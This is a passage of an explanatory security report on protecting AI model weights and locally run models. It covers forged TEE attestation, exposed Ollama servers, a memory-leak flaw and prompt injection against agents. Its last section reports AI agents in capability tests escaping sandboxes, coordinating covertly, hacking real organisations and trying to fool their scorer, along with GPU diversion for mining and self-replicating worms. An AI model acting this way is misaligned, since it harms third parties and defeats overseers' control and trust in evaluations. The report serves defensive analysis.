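The same forgery undermines Nvidia's GPU protection. The GPU signs its own report, but the owner relies on the processor's report to show that the GPU is connected to a protected virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU report from another computer as if it were their own, then ran programs with no protection, without having to break the GPU itself.

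An owner who accepts any genuine Intel chip therefore depends on the worst-guarded one in the world. Suppose a million processors have valid keys, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of giving up its key in a given year. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the owner accepts only 100 particular processors, the chance falls to 0.01%.

### The manufacturers' reply

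Intel says its memory encryption isn't meant to stop attacks that use a physical interposer, and notes that it documented this limit in 2021. It doesn't plan to list the first two attacks in the public register of vulnerabilities, but it recommends an optional integrity mode on newer processors, which helps against attacks that redirect memory, like Battering RAM. Intel's notice *TEE.fail*, published on 28 October 2025, left its position unchanged. AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope and plans no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

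The manufacturers never promised to stop these physical attacks, but many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator, who has the easiest physical access. The protection is still useful against an intruder who has taken over the host's software remotely, a tenant who has escaped from a container, or an administrator who can log in but can't open the server.

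Physical security doesn't stop attacks that use only software, and researchers published more of those in 2026. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the secret behind attestation keys from AMD's Milan generation of server processors without touching the hardware. It also cites two other 2026 attacks on AMD's protection, called Fabricked and StackWarp. Manufacturers can often fix software attacks with updates, so a model's owner should require recent updates before releasing the decryption key. But the Milan attack shows that a machine can still be insecure after proving it is up to date.

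### The same chip in three buildings

The equipment for TEE.fail costs no more than RAND's $1,000 budget for an OC1 attacker. Using it takes more skill than a typical amateur has, but Chuang and colleagues think hobbyists could manage it. The main protection for the weights is therefore the difficulty of getting to the server.

| Operator | Who could open the server | What confidential computing adds | What an owner could reasonably run there |
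|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded hyperscale site | A few employees, watched by guards and cameras | Protection from remote intruders, other tenants and most staff | Valuable private weights |
| Small rental firm | Its technicians, and perhaps the staff of a building it shares | The same, if the owner knows which machine it is using | Private weights of moderate value, after checking the site |
| Stranger's house | The operator, in private and for as long as he likes | Little more than a deterrent to casual snooping | Public models and data that needn't stay secret |

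At a hyperscale site, somebody would have to get an interposer past guards and biometric locks, attach it to the right server and retrieve the results. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, argues that this would be hard without leaving traces or involving people who might talk. KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff or a government could carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving any trace. Both may be right, since a corridor camera might record the technician even if the attack left no trace on the server.

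The post describes a government order to the provider as a less noticeable danger, and cites US national security letters, which forbid the recipient to tell the customer. Those letters legally cover records about customers rather than the contents of their machines, so a government would probably need another kind of order to get a model's weights.

The owner also has to trust some of the provider's software. Google publishes the firmware that starts its protected virtual machines but not its source code. Microsoft runs its own software layer beneath the customer's operating system, and customers can't fully check what is running there. An owner who mainly fears that Google or Microsoft itself might steal the model shouldn't rely on this protection.

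A small rental firm may have the same processors as Google but fewer guards. It may also rent space in a building where another company's technicians have keys. Suppose a thief pays one of them $50,000 to attach an interposer. That is only 1% of the value of a $5 million model, and TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, according to the post. Before uploading anything valuable, the model's owner should find out who can open the server and whether anyone would notice.

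When a model runs on a computer in a stranger's house, nobody else is watching the machine. The stranger may be honest or lack the skill to attack the hardware, but the model's owner can't verify either remotely. Some services are trying to use such machines anyway. Darkbloom, from the blockchain company Eigen Labs, runs AI models on other people's Macs. It relies on Apple's operating system to keep the Mac's owner out, because Macs lack the hardware memory encryption that servers have.

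### Proving where a machine is

The post notes that anyone could start Google's published firmware on a suitable server at home and get an attestation report that looked just like one from Google's data centre. Nothing in the report showed where the machine was.

Operators can fix this by signing a statement that they control a particular processor. The owner's key server then checks the processor's identity as well as its software. If a thief signs a report with a key from his own server, the operator won't have signed a statement for that processor, so the key server will reject the report.

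Microsoft and Amazon sign statements that a machine is in their cloud, although Amazon's Nitro system relies on Amazon's own isolation rather than Intel's or AMD's. When the post appeared, Google did this for one managed service but not for its ordinary protected virtual machines, though it was reportedly working on adding it to them. Intel had designed a standard form of the statement that any hosting company could use, but hadn't yet released the tools. Nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

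A group called Proof of Cloud instead has people check that specific hardware is under a specific provider's control. This could help customers of a small firm whose signature alone wouldn't reassure them much, but it is slow because somebody has to check each processor. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) also proposes having organisations vouch for machines, on the grounds that waiting for better hardware isn't realistic.

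Some blockchain networks have let anyone with a valid attestation report join and receive secrets. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join a test version of one such network and obtained a master secret. According to the post, every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join in other ways or added such restrictions.

A model owner with a few rented servers can check them without waiting for a standard. It can ask the hosting company for the identities of their processors, have somebody visit the site, and set its own key server to reject all other processors. When the operator sells or scraps a server, it should withdraw its approval, because the next owner would have plenty of time to take the server apart. These measures don't protect against someone who can open a server that is already approved.

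### Private inference services

Users can protect their prompts with the same technology. The user's device checks the attestation report, then releases the prompt rather than a decryption key for the weights.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple lists the software its servers run in a public log, and the user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running listed software can read it. Apple says the servers keep no data from a request after answering it, and that its own administrators can't see the data during processing. The company lets outside researchers inspect the software and takes detailed images of each server's components before sealing it, which should make an added interposer easier to notice.

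With Private Cloud Compute, Apple designs the processor, runs the data centre and operates the service, so users don't get the separation of roles that Schneier on Security describes. The public log still makes it difficult for Apple to send one person's requests to different software without someone being able to detect it. But the service addresses only part of the three-way trust problem, since Apple isn't trying to hide a model from another company's staff.

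AI developers are working with cloud providers on ways to hide a model from the operator of the machine it runs on. Gekker and colleagues list collaborations between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. The same methods could let a developer run a closed-weight model on a customer's own servers, which would suit a bank that doesn't allow its data to leave the building. But the bank would then have physical possession of the machine, so the developer would need a customer it trusts or hardware that resists physical attacks.

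### A module that never lets the weights out

In their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues propose hardware designed only for this purpose. Their secure weight module would store a model's weights and do all the model's calculations inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. It would accept requests and return answers, but would have no command for reading the weights.

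The module would store the weights in an area that the owner could write to only once, separate from the area for prompts and answers. Fixed connections between the two areas would prevent weights from moving into the second. If sensors detected somebody opening the enclosure, the module would erase its secrets. An interposer attack would be much harder because the wires carrying the weights would be inside the enclosure.

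The simpler design might also let engineers prove mathematically that the module does what it should, which is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU with billions of transistors. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked the module eighth in importance among possible AI security projects, and wider use of existing confidential computing fourth.

Nobody has built such a module for a leading AI model. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years from production. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%. The best B200 results meet that target, but the H100 results do not.

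Even a perfectly secure module would have to return the model's outputs, and a rival could use them to train another model, which is called distillation. Designers could make this harder by returning only the most likely tokens and adding a little noise. They would also have to decide who controls the module's cryptographic keys. If the manufacturer controls them, the owner depends on the manufacturer, much as owners of today's processors do.

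## Securing models on desktops, laptops and phones

The owner of a laptop or phone can run a model without sending prompts to anyone, but only if the model fits in the device's memory. The weights take up:

Memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 14 billion weights at 4 bits each needs about 7 GB, and one with a trillion needs about 500 GB. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits, so most people who run models at home rely on quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits with some loss of quality.

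| Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Where the 4-bit version fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 1 GB | 0.5 GB | Most recent phones |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | Phones with plenty of memory, ordinary laptops |
| 14 billion | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB | Mid-range gaming GPUs |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB | A gaming GPU with 24 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | Two such GPUs, or a desktop with a lot of shared memory |
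| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | A data centre server |

These figures are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the conversation. Ollama is a popular free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. In an example from its documentation, a 70-billion-weight model uses 42 GB, a fifth more than the 4-bit figure in the table. With the same allowance, a 24 GB card can hold about 40 billion 4-bit weights.

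The four-month lag behind closed models applies only to the strongest open-weight models. These generally have hundreds of billions of weights or more, so they don't fit on one consumer GPU, and the models that do fit must be further behind. How much this matters depends on the task. A 30-billion-weight model may summarise a letter well but is much more likely to fail at a long programming task.

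Most people run small models. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found that 87% of the models running on publicly visible Ollama servers took up less than 10 GB, and about 1% took up more than 50 GB. Most of these models are public, so stealing one would hurt the owner less than misusing the documents, passwords and internet connection on the same machine.

### Ollama servers open to the internet

Ollama accepts requests through a port, a numbered network channel that lets other programs use the model. If the port is open to the internet, strangers can use the model too. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, to look for such servers over 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that they found 175,108 in 130 countries.

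About 36% of the servers appeared in only one observation, while a core of about 23,000 appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of all observations. Home internet addresses sometimes change, so the total number of servers probably includes some machines more than once. The core of 23,000 is a better estimate of how many servers an attacker could rely on.

More than 48% of the servers advertised "tool calling", which lets a model use other software, and SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk. But in Ollama this label means only that the model is suited to using tools. The model can write a request to read a file, for example, but another program has to carry it out. The scan therefore doesn't show how many servers had any tools connected.

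Many of the servers weren't personal devices. SentinelLABS found 32% of them hosted by the largest cloud providers and another 32% on home and telecom networks.

Other surveys give very different totals. They include LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), a test by the security company Intruder, and a count by the blogger insecurestack in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026).

| Survey | When | What it counted | Servers |
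|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | Over 293 days | Seen at least once | 175,108 |
| SentinelLABS | Over 293 days | Seen more than 100 times | About 23,000 |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | All apparent Ollama servers | 21,100 |
| Censys | The same day | Those left after removing likely decoys | 10,600 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Those that answered a test question | 1,500 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Servers with no password | 12,269 |
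| insecurestack | April 2026 | Servers listed by the search engine Shodan | Over 25,000 |
| Intruder | 2026 | Those that answered "Hello", out of just over 5,000 | About 1,600 |

Much of the difference comes from how long each survey ran and what the researchers counted as an open server. Censys halved its total by removing machines that offered an implausible number of services at once, which suggested they were decoys set up by security researchers.

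All of the servers Intruder tried had already listed their models to a stranger, so its 31% response rate doesn't mean that the other 69% had passwords. Some of those may have been too slow to answer or lacked the memory to load the model.

It is also hard to tell how fast the problem is growing. In September 2025, researchers at Cisco found 1,139 servers through Shodan, and insecurestack's count seven months later was 22 times higher. Better coverage by Shodan probably explains most of the increase, because Censys found 21,100 servers in the same month as Cisco's search, and insecurestack's count is only about a fifth higher than that. He attributes part of the increase to better coverage but doubts that this explains all of it.

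### What a stranger gains from an open server

A stranger can use the model for free or resell its answers, as the LLMjackers did. This costs the owner much less at home than in the cloud. A gaming GPU that draws 450 watts around the clock uses 324 kilowatt-hours in 30 days, which costs about $32 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the owner might notice the constant fan noise before the electricity bill arrives.

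Private data is a bigger concern. Some people connect a model to a collection of documents so that it can answer questions about them. If that service is open to the internet, a stranger can ask the model which passwords the documents mention, without having to break into the file store. LeakIX adds that outsiders can sometimes copy an owner's privately trained weights.

The home internet address may also be useful to attackers, because websites tend to trust home addresses more than cloud ones. SentinelLABS warns that attackers could make malicious traffic appear to come from an ordinary household. They could do this through the model only if it had a working tool that can contact other sites.

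Warning the owners is difficult. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method. A cloud provider can switch off a customer's compromised machine, but nobody has similar control over a computer in someone's home.

### Ollama's default setting

According to Ollama's documentation, the program listens by default only on 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to talk to itself, so other machines can't connect. SentinelLABS also says that Ollama doesn't open its port to the network by default, but Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) says it listens on every network interface.

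The confusion may come from Docker, a program that runs software in containers. Ollama's container accepts connections from outside itself, and the usual command for starting it opens its port on all the host's network interfaces. Somebody who installs Ollama this way can expose it to the network without changing its settings.

Other owners open the port deliberately, perhaps to use a desktop's model from a phone. Ollama has no built-in password, and LeakIX reports that Ollama's maintainers don't plan to add one. The documentation explains how to put Ollama behind a web server or a tunnelling service, but the examples don't include a password, so an owner who copies one onto a machine reachable from the internet makes the model public.

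Even with the default setting, any program on the same computer can use the port. Ollama limits which web pages can connect to it through a browser, but the owner can loosen these limits, and one setting lets every browser extension connect.

Some of the models Ollama offers run on the company's servers instead of the user's device, so those servers process the user's prompts. Ollama says it doesn't store or log those prompts, but users who want nothing to leave their device can switch off the cloud features.

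### The 2026 memory leak

In May 2026 Cyera, which sells data security software, disclosed a flaw in Ollama that lets an attacker who can reach the server read parts of the program's memory without a password. The public register of vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2026-7482, with a severity of 9.1 out of 10.

The flaw is in the way Ollama converts model files. An attacker can supply a file whose stated data size is larger than the data it contains. Ollama reads past the end of the real data and copies whatever comes next in its memory into the new model. The attacker can then use Ollama's normal feature for publishing models to send himself the result.

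According to Cyera, the stolen memory can include prompts, earlier conversations and environment variables, which are settings where developers often keep access keys. On Windows, Ollama inherits all the user's environment variables, so it may hold keys for programs unrelated to AI. If a coding assistant uses the local model, the source code it sends may also leak.

The flaw affects versions before 0.17.1, according to the register's entry, quoted in The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026). Updating stops further leaks but can't recover anything an attacker has already taken. Cyera therefore advises owners whose servers were open to the internet to replace their keys and passwords too.

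Some machines will get the update much later than others. On Macs and Windows computers, Ollama downloads new versions automatically and installs them when the owner restarts it. On Linux, the owner has to run the installer again. Many of the servers that are always online presumably run Linux, so the most exposed machines may be the slowest to get the update.

Cyera estimates that about 300,000 servers were exposed, far more than SentinelLABS saw in 293 days, but doesn't explain the figure in its advisory. Even by the lower counts, there were thousands of possible victims. SentinelLABS had warned that one flaw could affect a large share of servers because so many use the same few models and file formats. This flaw was in Ollama itself, so an owner couldn't avoid it by choosing a less popular model.

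### When the device's owner is the thief

When a company ships a closed model inside an app or a device, the customer becomes a potential attacker. The customer's machine has to use the weights, but the company doesn't want the customer to copy them. As on a rented server, encrypting the file doesn't protect the weights while the model is running.

On an ordinary computer, the owner can control the operating system and inspect a running program's memory. Phones make this harder by keeping each app's files separate, though some owners can unlock their phones to remove this restriction. If a company ships a secret model to ten million phones, a single owner who extracts it could publish it for everyone else.

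A company can reduce the damage from model theft by keeping its best model on its own servers and putting only a smaller one on users' devices. This helps less if the small model is the company's main product, as with a company that makes software for reading medical scans.

Some companies adapt an open-weight model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A thief who knows which open model the company used only has to steal the added weights. Ten million of them at 16 bits each take up 20 MB.

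### Reading weights from electromagnetic signals

If the owner can't read the weights through software, he can try to infer them from the chip's physical behaviour. A processor's power use depends slightly on the numbers it is handling, and changes in power produce electromagnetic signals that a nearby antenna can pick up. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) tried this on two Nvidia devices.

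The first was a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar equipment. Horvath and colleagues placed a probe directly over its exposed chip while it ran an image-recognition model with two layers. Each weight had 8 bits, so it could have any of 256 values. They calculated the signal that each value should produce and chose the value whose signal best matched their recordings.

They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer. This typically took 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, whereas an earlier method had needed millions. They also chose the model's inputs so that only one unknown weight at a time affected the result, and the owner of a device can often choose inputs in the same way.

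The second device was an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU with 24 GB of memory, running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.2 1B. Using an antenna placed up to a metre away behind a sheet of glass, Horvath and colleagues could tell how many tokens the model was producing, but they didn't recover even one layer of it.

Researchers tested whether they could identify single weights. The GPU combined weights in groups of eight, and the researchers assumed they already knew seven and had to find the eighth, which had 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

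A real thief wouldn't know the other seven weights. Horvath and colleagues estimate that he might need to test up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) possibilities for each weight. Even that method needs a kind of control over the inputs that isn't normally possible with language models. They say the attack is not yet practical from a distance, and that metal shielding would stop it.

The owner of a gaming PC would normally find it much easier to copy the weights from memory than to use the electromagnetic method. That method is more relevant to sealed equipment that doesn't let its owner run other software, such as a camera or a factory robot. A company that puts a small, valuable model in such equipment should take the Jetson result seriously.

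### Splitting a model between the GPU and a protected area

Many phones and other devices have a trusted execution environment, but it is usually too small and slow to run a whole model. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) proposes leaving most of the calculation on the ordinary GPU and hiding only the information needed to interpret it.

As a simplified example, suppose the secret weight is 7. The company stores it on the GPU as two numbers, 1 and 3, and keeps a third number, 2, in the protected area. The weight can then be rebuilt as:

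7 = 1 + 2 × 3

If the input is 10, the GPU multiplies it by its two numbers, 1 and 3, and gets 10 and 30. The protected area calculates 10 + 2 × 30 = 70, which equals 7 × 10. The owner can see everything on the GPU but doesn't know how to combine the numbers. Zheng and colleagues also add decoy weights, shuffle the order of the real ones and disguise the input with random numbers.

In their tests, the protected models were as accurate as the originals. They ran at about 71% of the speed of a system that already used both the GPU and the protected area, so a task that took 10 milliseconds would take 14. An earlier method, GroupCover, ran at 56%. The slowdown compared with an entirely unprotected model could be larger.

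The defence also made theft less useful. Zheng and colleagues gave a simulated thief 10% of the original training data and full access to everything outside the protected area. The thief's copy was 0.56 times as accurate as a copy trained only on the model's answers. Without any protection, it was 2.6 times as accurate.

These results come from small image-recognition models, and the method doesn't yet work on the attention layers used in language models. It also assumes that nobody can break into the protected area, which is optimistic when a thief physically has the device. The paper is an unfinished draft with a placeholder in its abstract, so its numbers need independent checking.

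Even perfect protection of a model's weights wouldn't prevent distillation, which is harder to detect on a user's device than in the cloud. If a phone is offline, the company may never learn that someone has asked the model a million questions.

### Agents with the user's files and passwords

An AI agent is a program that lets a model take actions, such as reading email, editing files and running commands. On a personal computer, it often runs under the user's account, so it can open the same documents and use the same logged-in websites as the user. An attacker who gains control of the agent doesn't have to steal the user's passwords to reach those documents and websites.

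The software can have ordinary security flaws. One self-hosted assistant, ClawdBot, became popular so quickly that by May 2026 it was averaging 2.6 registered vulnerabilities a day, according to Intruder's team in The Hacker News (2026). At that rate, an owner who updated it once a week would be about 18 vulnerabilities behind by each update. The count partly reflects how many people were examining a famous program, and many of the flaws may have been minor, but it is still high for software with access to its owner's inbox.

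Attackers can also get in through add-ons, which extend what an agent can do and usually run with the agent's permissions. Some add-ons contain only written instructions for the model, so a virus scanner may find nothing suspicious. A familiar publisher's name doesn't guarantee that an add-on is safe. In the 2026 Fireworks case, the attacker used stolen credentials to publish a malicious extension, so users could have installed it believing it came from a company they trusted.

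An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means putting instructions in something the agent will read. Suppose a user asks an agent to sort the day's email, and one message contains hidden instructions to find recent bank statements and send them to another address. The model receives the user's request and the email as text, and it may treat both as instructions. SentinelLABS warns that the instructions can also be inside an image, and 22% of the servers in its survey had models that could read images.

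The risk from each email or web page may be tiny, but agents read a lot of them. Suppose an agent reads 50 a day, one in 10,000 contains a malicious instruction, and the agent obeys one in 20 of those instructions. In a year it will read about 18,000 items, nearly two of them malicious. The chance of a successful attack that year is about 9%.

Running the model locally keeps the user's files away from a cloud provider, but it doesn't prevent data theft by prompt injection. The agent still reads messages from strangers and can still send data out. An attacker needs both of these abilities, plus access to something private. An agent that reads the web but can't open the user's files has little to leak, and one that drafts emails but can't send them gives the user a chance to notice an attack before any data leaves.

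### Which defences to set up first

The first defence for a local model server is to keep its port off the internet. This costs nothing, and it would have protected an owner from strangers exploiting the 2026 memory leak. The owner can check that the port is unreachable by trying to connect from a phone with its Wi-Fi switched off. Choosing an unusual port number doesn't hide the server, since more than a quarter of the Ollama servers Censys found were on ports other than the default. The owner can still use the model away from home by connecting through a VPN.

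The next step is to add a password, especially if other people share the network. Ollama doesn't have one built in, so the owner has to put another program in front of it that requires a password and encrypts the connection. The device also needs protection, because a thief who takes an unlocked laptop can bypass these measures. A screen lock and an encrypted disk are enough against most thieves.

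The third defence is to give the model or agent its own account or its own machine. On Linux, the standard Ollama installer creates a separate account for the server. An agent needs more care, because it is useful only if it can reach some of the user's information. It could have its own email address, a folder with copies of the files it needs and a payment card with a low limit.

This should come first for anyone who runs an agent, because prompt injection works without an open port. Suppose a successful attack would cost the user $5,000 and the chance of one is 9% a year, as in the example. The expected loss is $450 a year. A separate account that limits the damage to $500 would reduce that to $45, so spending an afternoon setting one up is probably worthwhile. A separate machine gives stronger protection, because a flaw in the operating system can let an intruder move between accounts.

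Updates and verified downloads come last. They still matter, but an owner who has taken the other measures depends less on installing every fix immediately. Model files should come from the developer's page or a well-known host, and the owner can compare a file's digital fingerprint with the published one. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since the publisher released it, but it doesn't show that the publisher is trustworthy.

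A fingerprint also doesn't protect against an attacker who publishes with stolen credentials, as in the Fireworks case. Waiting a week before installing new add-ons or features gives other people time to discover problems. It makes sense to install security fixes without this delay, because attackers can use the flaw until the fix is installed.

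## When the AI system on the host is itself the attacker

Prompt injection requires an outsider, but an AI system can also carry out an attack without any outsider's help. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had done so, breaking into other organisations' computers during tests of how well the models could hack.

Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents among a data centre's possible insiders. The label fits because an agent starts out on a machine inside the facility, usually has some credentials for installing software or fetching data, and often has the job of writing and running code. Many of the 38 attacks on RAND's list are ways for an outsider to gain this kind of access.

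Most threat models assume that an attack begins outside the facility. On a supercomputer, a remote intruder normally has to start in the access zone, but an AI agent running on the machine starts in the computing zone, where NIST's guidance gives logging the lowest priority.

The usual precautions against insiders don't help much either, because vetting and the threat of prison work only on people. An owner can also start a thousand agents with one command. Suppose each has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated workspace it runs in. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one gets out is:

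1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

If the agents can communicate, the one that gets out can show the others how.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

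The agents could still reach a shared store of software packages, which OpenAI ran so that they could install programs without going online. Agents found that they could use the store to leave one another messages. The store itself could connect to the internet, and they used it to get online.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. For the investigation, OpenAI let two staff from the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the agents' records.

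The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used credentials that its users had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process the company's datasets, copied four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of servers.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
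|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Left messages in the package store, then used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator's powers over the store | Staff investigated an alert but decided the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Used the store so heavily that it failed | Took it offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Found another flaw, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face | Network controls blocked a direct connection but not the detour through the store |
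| 19–20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own research cluster | Investigated a new alert, stopped the test and contacted Hugging Face |

In early July, the managers responsible for incident response didn't know how much the agents were communicating. If staff had stopped the test after the alert on 27 June, they would probably have prevented the attack two weeks later.

The events of 19 July also show why ending an agent's job may not solve the problem. Agents running a different internal model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to make themselves administrators again.

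### What the agents were after

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI's unsolved tasks make up only 22% of the total. If both figures are right, models must have reached some of the correct answers another way.

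The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject flags obtained by cheating. According to METR, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were looking for solutions online.

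As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check that the agents were trying to get around, so they could have submitted the flags and passed without attacking anyone.

METR's explanation is more convincing because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. The three investigators couldn't read them all in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the analysis. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled them. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report.

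An owner planning for rogue agents should consider how readily these agents cooperated. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began joined in, although they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Someone trying to recruit 480 human employees for the same purpose would have been reported long before finishing. Some of the agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing but would give the others useful information.

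### Anthropic's open internet connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

Anthropic had told these agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left a connection open, so they could reach the internet without escaping. In four runs, the fictional company Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website, so Claude attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

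In another run, Claude published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the last run, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The break-ins mostly relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

The three models behaved differently when they found evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after breaking in.

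Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a failure to give the models the right goals. It has an interest in that explanation, but its argument is good because it had given the models false information in their instructions. The argument is weakest for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after recognising that the systems were real.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins, so owners can't assume that a victim will warn them about what their agents are doing.

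### Computing power as a motive

Neither company describes an agent trying to collect computing power. In the closest case, Mythos 5 tried and failed to get money for a phone number so that it could open the email account it needed to publish the package.

The best-known report of an agent taking computing power is in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from an Alibaba-affiliated team about training an agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and patterns consistent with cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary intruder or a badly configured network.

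The alerts kept recurring, so the researchers compared their times with the training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the model's logs showed that it had started the actions that caused the traffic. The paper also reports an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and the diversion of GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining, neither of which was in the task instructions.

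The paper's explanation, that the behaviour emerged as "instrumental side effects" of training the agent to use tools, is an inference from these observations. "Instrumental" usually means useful for achieving another goal, but the researchers don't identify a goal that mining would have helped with. They also don't say how many GPUs were involved, how much currency the agent mined or who would have received it, and they include no extracts from the logs.

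It isn't clear that ROME was responsible. The paper describes the incident in its section on preparing training data, and the team used several other models to produce that data. Malicious instructions hidden in the material the agents were reading could also have caused the mining. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the story to a wider audience but describes only an attempt at mining, while the paper reports that GPUs were diverted.

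Mining would also be a poor way for an agent to get more computing power. If an H100 earns about 7 cents an hour, as estimated earlier, it would have to mine for 39 hours to pay for one hour on another H100 at $2.74. An agent that already controls a GPU would do better to use it directly. This makes deliberate resource-gathering a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the paper is wrong, because an agent can do things that make no economic sense.

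### Tests of self-replication

An agent has a more direct use for other people's GPUs if it can copy itself onto them. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on the separate skills this would require, such as obtaining computing power, and the best models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute cautions that models may not succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence while somebody might be trying to stop them.

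Suppose copying requires five steps and a model has a 60% chance of completing each. If attempts are independent, it completes all five only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). But if the model can retry a failed step up to twice, its chance of completing each step rises to 94%, and its chance of completing all five rises to about 72%.

Later studies tested the whole sequence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) found that open-weight models could already break into simple targets and set up working copies of themselves there, and that frontier models succeeded much more often. One of the open models, with 122 billion weights, needs two H100s, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. Two smaller ones each run on a single A100, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

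In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop it by fixing the flaws those attacks exploit. This one used an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each machine, and ran the model on GPUs it had already captured. The attacker therefore pays nothing for each new infection, and no AI company can cut off the model.

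*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises 15 week-long experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines, in which the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. The worm also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended.

Guan and colleagues made the network vulnerable on purpose, so the 62% figure doesn't show how far the worm would spread in a well-run company. They also made no effort to hide the worm. Fixing flaws, revoking stolen credentials and dividing the network into separate parts would still stop it from spreading.

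### Where a copied model could run

Unlike an open-weight model, a closed model would have to steal its own weights before it could copy itself. Developers usually keep the weights on the servers that run the model, while the agent's commands run in a separate workspace, so the agent would have to break out of the workspace and into those servers. In its six runs, Anthropic found no case of Claude trying to copy itself out.

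If a frontier model got hold of its own weights, it would still need hardware that could run them. A trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight (500 GB) would fit on one server with eight H100s.

| Host | Could it run the copy? | What that means for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Shared supercomputer | Yes, if it has enough large GPUs | The copy could pass for a researcher's long job, so somebody has to know what each job is for |
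| Dedicated AI data centre | Easily | Eight of 100,000 accelerators is 0.008%, too few to show up in total usage |
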